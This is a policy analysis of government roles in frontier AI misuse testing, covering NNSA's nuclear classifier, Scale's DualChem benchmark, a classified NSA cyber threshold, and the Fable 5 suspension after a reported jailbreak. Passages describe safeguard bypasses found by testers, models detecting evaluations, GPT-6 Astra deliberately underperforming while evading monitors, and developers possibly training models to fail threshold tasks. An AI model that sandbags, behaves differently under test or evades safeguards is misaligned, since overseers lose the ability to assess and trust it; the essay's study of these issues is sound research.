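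Anthropic now also publishes less on the subject. Its late-2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on radiological and nuclear risks, alongside those on chemistry and biology. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, lists tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, but none on nuclear weapons. The summaries for the later Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 models (Anthropic, 2026) also mention chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear weapons. The company may still run nuclear tests and leave them out of its summaries, perhaps because the results are secret or unremarkable, but there is no public evidence that NNSA tested any of the models released after March 2026.

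Anthropic could keep using the classifier after the partnership ends, because it has the list and can run the classifier without NNSA's help. But the list will age, and without NNSA, nobody at Anthropic can check whether a new kind of question belongs on it or whether a revised classifier still gives the labels a weapons expert would.

### DualChem

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published in October 2026, came out of a longer and less secretive collaboration. Scale signed a research agreement with the Center in February 2025. According to FedScoop, Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Government specialists then helped decide what the benchmark should cover and how to categorize its questions.

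Chemistry experts, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed each one. The questions cover designing, making and purifying molecules, checking the result, and managing information. Older safety benchmarks consist mostly of plainly harmful requests, but Scale wanted realistic questions that either a student or a poisoner might ask. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, gave FedScoop the example of asking how to synthesise a protein.

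Scale tested people as well as models. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry answered about 32% of the tasks correctly alone and about 48% with a language model's help. This 16-percentage-point gain is closer to a measure of uplift than the models' own scores, because it compares people with and without the tool. However, the tasks were written, and beginners in a real laboratory have gained much less from chatbots.

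People with help did about as well as the average model working alone (about 50%) and much worse than the best one (67%). *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), a study on Scale's research site, similarly found that models alone often beat the novices using them on tasks done entirely on a computer. Those novices were about four times as accurate as a group without AI, a much larger gain than in DualChem, where people with the model's help did only 1.5 times as well as those without it. The difference may be partly because the chemists already had a degree in the subject. A developer could therefore get a high or low figure for uplift by choosing whom to recruit, and people who ask governments for a threat model should ask what training the likely attackers have.

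In DualChem, the models mostly answered even the questions they recognised as risky, so a developer can't assume that a model will refuse when it spots a danger. Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may be insufficient. A separate classifier is one alternative, but chemistry would be hard for it. NNSA's experts could label a nuclear prompt as concerning or harmless, whereas the DualChem questions were chosen because both labels fit. A classifier that saw one question at a time would have to flag nearly all of them or nearly none. A classifier that saw a user's whole history would do better.

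It is unclear how much secret knowledge went into DualChem. Neither Scale nor FedScoop mentions classified information. The government's specialists worked on the scope and the categories, which is most like a corrected priority. Someone who knows where weapons programmes struggled could ask for more questions on purification without giving a reason. But they may have relied entirely on textbooks. The choice of chemistry doesn't settle the question, because the public literature would be enough to justify it.

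Scale has kept the questions private. Max Fenkell, who runs its government relations, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test rather than the subject. Secrecy keeps the score reliable, but it also makes it harder for a developer to find out what went wrong. A company whose model scores 67% can't tell whether the model knows how to make dangerous compounds or how to purify harmless ones, unless Scale or the Center also provides the results by category.

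The benchmark will also become less useful over time, because a question that every new model answers correctly no longer separates one model from the next. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, written for the research institute RAND, that this has already happened to many biology tests, and that recent gains were concentrated in the hard tasks thought to matter most for real risks. DualChem's best score still leaves some room for improvement. Once models approach the maximum score, Scale will need harder questions, and the easiest way to write them may be to ask the government's chemists for more than categories.

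## Testing cyber capabilities against a classified threshold

Scale AI keeps the DualChem questions private but publishes the scores. By contrast, the US government classifies both its benchmark for computer attacks and the score that counts as dangerous, and it shows developers their own results only when officials consider it appropriate. President Trump ordered the benchmark on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, though a 2024 presidential memorandum had already called for classified cyber tests.

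The order followed the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic delayed the model's release and gave a preview to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

### What section 3 requires

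Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test and a voluntary framework for developers. The Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA share responsibility for both. They must consult several White House officials and NIST, but the order doesn't mention the Center or TRAINS.

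The three agencies build and maintain a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model is a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials, none of whom has a veto.

The order doesn't make it entirely clear what the director determines. It says only "such a determination", after a sentence that covers both the threshold and the sharing of results. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, say the agencies set the threshold and the director applies it. The Office of Senator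 Budd (2026), in a letter to the White House, also says the agencies set the threshold, but adds that the director decides when to share results. The NSA knows far more about hacking than the Treasury does, so its director will probably have the most influence on all three decisions.

The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order sets no deadline or minimum content for this, so a company might get a detailed report, a single word or nothing.

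The framework is voluntary for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered and, if so, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together, mainly to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the partners get it three weeks before general release, officials could start testing about seven weeks before general release.

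An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China. According to Breaking Defense, White House adviser David Sacks reportedly led the opposition to that draft, and he welcomed the change because companies could comply without delaying their releases. The change is a loss for testers. Outside evaluators have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the short time companies give them, according to Theo Bearman, one of the researchers quoted by Rosen and O'Brien.

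Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute to support it, and the order cites none. The order also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer that disputes a designation can't rely on the order in court.

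Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained on X: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about models on sale, which the NSA can test much as any customer could. But the NSA can't test an unreleased model that the company hasn't handed over, so a company that stays out of the programme can probably avoid the label until release. By then the label has little formal effect, because it only triggers a request for early access. It could still hurt the company if customers or export officials took it as proof that the model was dangerous.

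### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and a few others. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies in the process would see the details. Unlike the threshold, the framework isn't classified, but an official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

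Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those criteria. This definition doesn't quite match the order, which covers only cyber capabilities and doesn't mention whether a model is open or closed. Perhaps the framework narrows the set of candidate models and the classified test then decides which ones are covered, in which case a developer would have to guess at two standards.

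The framework also reportedly requires secure storage and detailed access logs for models under review, and limits employees' access to them. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) takes this limit to cover the developer's own staff. If so, a company could be unable to use its best model for much of its work for a month, and its engineers would find it harder to fix the problems testers found. The limit would also prevent the company from relying on an untested model internally. Many earlier proposals for regulating AI overlooked such internal use.

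Nolan also reports that officials want to test models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate result but leaves the company less time to act on it. Asking whether a model under development is covered also becomes less useful, because the answer may come after the company has planned the launch.

Smaller developers complain that they have no say. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and some smaller companies worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. The framework leaves out open-weight models, so their makers avoid a review but also go without that approval, and they don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026),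 a source says the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about.

Leaving out open models saves work, since the NSA can download them once they are public. But an early test would be worth more for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas Anthropic can switch off a closed model within hours. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests that the exclusion will get harder to defend if open models catch up with closed ones at hacking.

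"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August. He didn't name any companies or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, installing it on government computers or using it to test the security of classified networks.

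The distinction matters because the NSA also hacks foreign networks. It was already experimenting with a version of Mythos, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, partly to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A company that lends the NSA a model for a safety test may not want the agency to use it for espionage during the same 30 days. The order calls for "use" requirements on the government's access, but the framework's terms on this aren't public.

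In mid-August, officials were still working on testing standards and on the roles of NIST and CISA. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished in September. It remained unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### What a developer learns from a threshold it can't see

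Suppose the NSA tells a company only that its new model is covered. The company knows that the US government's best-informed hackers take the model's abilities seriously, and it can tighten safeguards, watch users more closely or limit the model to customers it trusts. But it doesn't know which ability led to that decision. A model that is unusually good at finding flaws in web browsers needs different safeguards from one that can hide in a power company's network for months.

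The company could learn more by comparing releases. If one model scored 61 on the company's own cyber tests and wasn't covered, and its successor scored 68 and was covered, the threshold probably corresponds to a score between the two. This works only while the NSA leaves the threshold unchanged, but the agencies are expected under the order to keep the benchmark up to date.

Even a precise threshold would provide only part of a threat model, because it concerns only what an AI model can do. The NSA may well have considered the likely attackers too, for example by setting the threshold at the point where AI would give criminals a skill that only states have now. If so, the label reflects valuable intelligence about attackers that the developer can't infer from the label alone.

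There are still good reasons for secrecy. A realistic test might use software flaws that the NSA has found and not reported, and publishing the tasks would expose them. Even a list of the skills tested would reveal to foreign states which skills worry the NSA, perhaps because US networks are weak against them. Developers can also train a model for a public test, usually to raise its score. But a company that wants to avoid the label would want a lower score. It could teach its model to fail those particular tasks while keeping the underlying skill, or stop improving the model just below the threshold. That is harder if the company doesn't know the tasks or the threshold.

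The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't catch mistakes, some of which come from chance alone. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model that solves at least 60 is covered. A model that solves 57% of such tasks on average should not be covered. But if the tasks are independent, its score will vary with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.57 × 0.43), or about 5 tasks, so it will reach 60 about 30% of the time. With 400 tasks and the threshold still at 60%, it would be covered about 12% of the time. A developer that sees only the label can't tell whether its model scored 61 or 90, so it doesn't know when a low margin would justify asking for another test.

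Underestimating a model's capabilities is more dangerous than overestimating them. If the testers set up the model's tools badly or give it too little time, a model that could break into a bank may get a harmless score. The developer would be best placed to spot the problem, but a company whose model has been cleared has little reason to complain. Showing companies their scores would therefore do more to correct false alarms than missed dangers.

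Secrecy also makes it harder for a company to book computing power, brief customers and choose a launch date. A month's delay can matter when a rival releases a new model every few weeks. Companies told Axios they wanted to know early whether the models they were developing were likely to be covered.

Not every part of the test needs the same secrecy.

| Part of the test | Risk of showing it to a developer | What the developer could do with it |
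|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Exposes secret flaws and allows training for the test | Rerun the test on each new model |
| List of skills | Hints at what the NSA fears | Add the same skills to its own tests |
| Threshold | Allows the company to stop just below it | Plan releases and safeguards |
| Its own model's score for each skill | Reveals some of the skills tested | Find errors and aim safeguards at the right skill |
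| Label | Almost none | Tighten safeguards in general |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks and weakest for a model's own scores. The government could give those scores to two or three cleared employees at each company and approve a general instruction that they could pass on to their colleagues. The phrase "as appropriate" allows this, but it also allows the NSA to share nothing.

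Companies' own thresholds can be more open. OpenAI publishes a definition of "Critical" cyber capability, and in September 2026 it announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached that level (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Outsiders can read the definition and argue about whether OpenAI applied it properly, but OpenAI both wrote the definition and judged its own model by it.

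### Checking the NSA's judgement

The Federation of American Scientists makes the same complaint about the NSA director. By its reading of the order, one official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch his errors. It argues that this weakens the scheme's credibility. Even if the agencies set the threshold together, the NSA helps write the test and then interprets the result.

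The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, non-profit laboratories that work for government sponsors. Its candidates are MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a MITRE centre for national security engineering, and a centre for communications and computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have worked on AI and computer security and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision.

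The Federation accepts that another step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The delay may be a bigger problem than it admits. If an assessor took ten of the 30 days to repeat the NSA's tests, the company would have less time to respond to the findings. An assessor could avoid most of this delay by checking the benchmark once or twice a year and rerunning only the tests with results close to the threshold. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing appropriations, so the money would have to come from current budgets.

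These centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government. The Institute for Defense Analyses' centre has done mathematical research for the NSA for decades, so it would be checking its own customer's work. It could still catch technical errors, such as a badly configured test, because correcting them would cause little embarrassment, but it might be slower to tell the NSA that its threshold was in the wrong place.

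Rosen and O'Brien quote Bearman suggesting a broader remedy, in which the government sets standards for giving qualified third parties access to models. Bearman doubts that government testers alone can keep pace with the number of new models. Private evaluators would add more capacity than four defence centres, but their staff might need clearances to use the classified benchmark, and some of them depend on developers' money or goodwill. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan would go further and put oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

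The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Nobody outside the process can tell why one bank gets early access to a model that finds software flaws and its competitor doesn't.

### What the threshold leaves out

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so section 3 would not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but could give a lot of help to someone making a biological virus. Bearman wants the government to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, as well as AI that can do AI research on its own. To assess weapons risks, developers still have to rely on the Center's agreements and on individual agencies such as NNSA. The specialists they need may also be busy with cyber tests, because the order sets deadlines for those.

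A secret threshold would be harder to set for biology. The NSA can run a model against a copy of a real network and see whether it gets in. Biological tests have to use harmless stand-ins, so officials would rely more on outsiders to judge whether the results were meaningful.

The 30-day access window also depends on a planned release date. A company that keeps a model for its own use has no such date, so it can keep a very capable model indefinitely without starting the window. Joe O'Brien wants the benchmark to include such models. His concern is reasonable. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to agents involved in a test of an unreleased model.

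### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it had other ways to control a model. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

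The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had received only oral evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had described in a report how to get Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

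Anthropic then checked whether this was uplift. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If this is right, Fable gave an attacker nothing that a cheaper model didn't already offer. The government could have made the same comparison before sending the letter, or asked Anthropic to make it.

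This is the company's own account, but the government may have had a different worry. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected. Only Fable's safeguards kept its users from Mythos's abilities, so an official might reasonably have feared that the next jailbreak would expose those abilities, even if this one hadn't.

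On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted all the controls, and Fable was available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says researchers at the Center tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

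None of this formally contradicts the order. The bar on licensing applies only to section 3, and the government used its export control powers. The voluntary framework didn't exist yet, and there is no public sign that the NSA had designated either model. Transformer calls the decision arbitrary because it didn't follow from formal tests or agreed thresholds. That seems fair on the public evidence, although a classified test could have played a part without outsiders knowing.

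For a developer, the order of events matters more than the legal basis. Officials first asked Anthropic to hold the models back, and it refused. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also mentions a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, citing Politico. The compulsory order came afterwards. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but this cooperation didn't protect the company from the order.

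Anthropic responded by offering more cooperation than the executive order calls for. It promised to give officials early access to its safeguards as well as its models, share its misuse reports with them before publication, assign staff to work alongside the testers, and provide computing power for government research. It may have wanted to do much of this anyway, since it has long supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a clear legal process. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove observes that the risk of another shutdown could have disrupted the sale.

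OpenAI got a similar request. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had planned a general launch, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". The request to OpenAI makes it harder to attribute the Anthropic case to Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon, since OpenAI had no such feud.

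The Center for American Progress, a think tank fiercely critical of Trump, concludes from these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. One forced suspension and one granted request show that a large American developer takes a serious risk if it refuses, but they don't amount to a system in which every model needs a permit. Smaller developers and those that publish their weights have so far had more freedom, mostly because the government hasn't asked them for anything. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

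### What had become public by December 2026

By early December 2026 the government had not publicly named any covered frontier models or released any results from the classified benchmark. It is unclear whether any company had handed over a model under the new framework rather than under its older agreement with the Center.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which he doesn't name. They may include Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6, which would make the claim less dramatic, or models that their developers never announced.

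The same report adds detail about the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December. The two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the NSA and the Center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Asking companies to pause research goes well beyond anything in section 3, which covers access to models before release.

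He thinks the officials handled the matter smartly and proactively, and the result looks better than the suspension in June. The companies explained what they had found, the NSA could judge how much it mattered, and other organisations got specific advice on protecting their systems. All this required conversation between people who could see the details, which a label from a secret test can't replace.

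## Judging whether government knowledge improved an assessment

Outsiders rarely see what a developer and the NSA or NNSA tell each other. A customer or legislator who wants to know whether classified knowledge improved a misuse assessment has to rely on what the developer publishes. That is usually a paragraph or two in a system card, the report a developer releases with a new model.

A government test can be worthwhile without adding any secret knowledge. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives several reasons for letting outsiders test a model: to confirm the company's claims, to add an independent method, and to supplement the company's expertise. A government chemist using only public knowledge can do the first two. The threat model itself improves only when experts supply something the company lacked, and even that may be skill the company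 could have hired elsewhere rather than classified knowledge.

### Four signs, from weakest to strongest

| Sign | What a reader might see | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Bare mention | "Government experts tested the model" | They had two days and asked textbook questions |
| Described test | "Weapons specialists tested it for three weeks with its safeguards off" | They found nothing new, or the company ignored them |
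| Reported change | "On their advice we moved a threshold" | The company would have moved it anyway, or the advice needed no secrets |
| Confirmed change | A cleared outsider has read the advice and compared the threat model before and after | The secret information was wrong |

Some signs are stronger evidence than others because they are much less likely to appear when the government added nothing. As an invented example, suppose half of all government tests give the developer useful secret knowledge. If every company mentions its test whether or not it was useful, a mention leaves a reader's estimate at 50%. If companies report a change after 60% of the useful tests and 20% of the others, a reported change raises the estimate to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If a reader with a security clearance then confirms 90% of the useful tests among these and wrongly confirms 10% of the others, a confirmation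 raises the odds from 3 to 1 to 27 to 1, or about 96%.

A description of a test mostly helps readers rule out conclusions the test can't support. If specialists tested only chemistry, for example, the result offers no reassurance about nuclear weapons. OpenAI has similarly argued that the most useful reports on outside evaluations in general specify which claim the test was meant to examine.

The scale does not capture cases where a cleared expert compares a threat model with classified files and concludes that it was already right. This is also a success, because the company has good reason to be more confident in its model, but outsiders would see no change. The company should report this result too, and say what the expert reviewed. A cleared reader could check the claim as easily as a reported change, provided the company had kept a dated copy of its threat model from before the briefing.

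### What the companies have published

None of the public statements from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind described below reaches the top of the scale. The table gives the strongest sign in each.

| Company and subject | What it disclosed about government help | Strongest sign |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research, February 2025 | Used no classified information; a full nuclear evaluation would need the Energy Department | None |
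| Anthropic, Claude 4, May 2025 | NNSA tests for nuclear risks; results unpublished | Described test |
| Anthropic, nuclear classifier, August 2025 | NNSA's warning signs became a safeguard | Reported change |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent, September 2025 | The Center found security flaws, which OpenAI fixed | Reported change, but no secrets needed |
| Google, Gemini 3, November 2025 | The British institute had early access | Bare mention |
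| Anthropic, Fable 5, July 2026 | Researchers at the Center tested the old and new safeguards | Described test |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The British institute tested the model's alignment; private firms tested for misuse | Described test, but not of misuse |

Anthropic's nuclear work is the best example. In its Claude 4 report, the company said that it ran no nuclear evaluations itself and that, to protect sensitive information, NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance. Readers can therefore tell who did the testing, in what field, and roughly how much information came back. The classifier then gave the public a safeguard that would probably not exist in the same form without NNSA. But only NNSA's own experts, who helped build the classifier, have confirmed that it reflects the secret knowledge correctly.

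OpenAI's 2025 statements are fairly specific about which fields were tested. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), compiled by a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists the Center as having tested "Cyber, biological, and chemical capabilities and safeguards". The British institute tested much the same areas. For results, however, readers had to rely on the company's own summary of the evaluators' key findings. Evaluators could publish independently only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their text. If a test uses classified material, government reviewers must also clear what is published about it.

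The newer system cards are longer but contain less about government help with misuse assessments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model that the company rated "Critical" for cyber capability, so readers would most hope to find the NSA or the Center there. The outside testers it describes for cyber capability and safeguards are all private: Irregular, a security company; SecureBio, a biosecurity group; and four unnamed red-teaming organisations. The short OpenAI safety summary published the same day mentions "internal and external jailbreak testing" but names no government tester either. The British institute appears in the card's sections on alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend) and on how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, though someone who skimmed the contents page might mistake this work for a weapons test.

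Government help may still have gone into the GPT-6 Astra assessment. OpenAI describes the safeguards section as a "public summary of our internal Safeguards Report", and the internal report contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI also shared its biological scenarios with "select trusted third parties". Both descriptions are consistent with help from a cleared expert at a national laboratory, but also with help only from university professors.

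The same card has a better statement about a two-day workshop OpenAI held with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, including virologists and synthetic biologists, to prepare for models that might help an expert create a novel pathogen. OpenAI reports that the workshop "helped us better define our threat models for key bottlenecks", which it lists in general terms, from creative ideation to laboratory automation. It also reports that the workshop added to the safeguards under consideration. The statement identifies a reported change, the kind of experts involved and the subject they advised on. OpenAI published it without revealing the scenarios, so it could presumably write a similar paragraph about government advice.

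For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on threat modelling and on weapons and cyber capabilities. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a long commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights a finding by the British institute, again about misaligned behaviour.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards vary substantially in how they describe outside testers and often omit the methods. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined what was missing from the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed on chemical and biological tests. If a company omits the methods of its own tests that involve no classified information, secrecy is unlikely to be the only reason it says little about a government test.

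Company policies don't require much more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 90% for its commitment to share evaluation results, including with the government, but only 50% for replication by third parties, which the policy did not require. Anthropic promised in the policy to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needed stronger protections, but that notice would not show outsiders what the government told the company.

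### What the testers found

A useful test of any published finding is whether a skilled outsider with the same access could have made it from public information. If so, the finding may be valuable, but it isn't evidence that classified knowledge helped. Most of what the Center and the British institute are known to have found in developers' systems required skill but not classified knowledge.

In 2025 the Center found a way to attack ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day of hearing about them, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarises the company's account. The testers combined ordinary software flaws with a weakness specific to AI, which is the kind of work good security researchers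 do professionally. The fix protected the agent's users from attack rather than stopping them from attacking others, so it would hardly change a threat model for weapons.

The British institute started testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and met the company's staff roughly once a week. It had special configurations of the system and resources unavailable to the public, which helped it find failures that outside attackers would have had more trouble reproducing. The advantage was access, which OpenAI could give to a university just as easily. That September, Anthropic described its work with the two institutes in similar terms. Their testers had found a general way around Claude's safeguards, and the company redesigned part of the system instead of only fixing that flaw. This is a more substantial change than most companies report, but again Anthropic credited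 the testers' expertise and their access to its systems.

The Center also published reports. NIST lists joint tests with the British before the release of two American models in late 2024, and evaluations of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, most recently DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 included 40 publicly available cyber challenges, so anyone could have repeated that part. The model solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model.

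NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write a complete attack when given a software flaw. OpenAI's testers used the same benchmark. The two institutes found that the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Some cyber tests are harder to classify. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes how the British institute tested three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, against a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike most earlier exercises of this type, Zero Energy had no planted weakness, and security specialists had reviewed its design, so the models had to find their own way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five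 hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Twelve runs can't rule out a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that rate would be worrying. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

People who know how states break into networks would be well suited to design such a test. The institute has links with them through the Centre, but it is not public whether any of them helped. Private testers have produced alarming results with no known access to government secrets. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, though Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

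An agency could measure fairly directly what classified knowledge adds by running an uplift study on testers. It would give the same model to two teams of equal skill for the same length of time, one with access to the classified files and one without, and compare what they find. If the uncleared team found nearly everything the cleared team did, developers could avoid much of the work of obtaining clearances. No government has announced such a trial, and it would take up scarce specialists' time, but one trial in each field would answer a question that system cards have left open for years.

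That leaves NNSA's nuclear work as the clearest public example in which secrets were probably necessary. A government would withhold findings that depend on secrets, so an outsider can't infer much about how many exist from the few that have been published.

A tester with relevant classified knowledge can still reach the wrong conclusion if the model behaves differently when tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that advanced models can detect evaluations with up to 80% accuracy and adjust their answers. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform without being caught. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than the earlier model. A statement that experts with security clearances found nothing worrying therefore deserves less weight than one that they found a problem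 and the company fixed it.

Companies rarely document such fixes. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from governments, universities and independent evaluators. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. The researchers counted a response only if the company published it and credited the finding, so the 154 include problems that companies fixed quietly. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider group of 211 findings, and only one of the 40 involved binding action.

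The study covers public reports, so it can't show what happens to secret findings. Companies might take those more seriously because the agency asking can impose export controls, or they might neglect them because no journalist will follow up.

### The June 2026 halt to publication

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June 2026 that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the Center to pause publication of its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order signed a week earlier. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Center was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

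Both reasons are understandable, but neither explains much. An office might well stop publishing for a few weeks while its superiors decide who is in charge of testing, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the Center was already doing. The White House announced in August that the testing framework was finished, yet ABC News reported in November that the Center had stopped publishing its research. The concern about misuse would justify removing details from a report, but it doesn't explain why the public can't have a short summary, especially when OpenAI itself advertises what its models can do to well-protected systems.

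The halt was also incomplete, since the Kimi K3 assessment appeared on 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's report. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, or for work shared with the British, who would probably have published anyway. Either exception would be odd if the aim was to avoid helping attackers, because a report that a freely downloadable model will attempt cyberattacks is more useful to a criminal than a report on a closed model, whose maker can ban him. The report is also useful to defenders, which is presumably why the two institutes published it.

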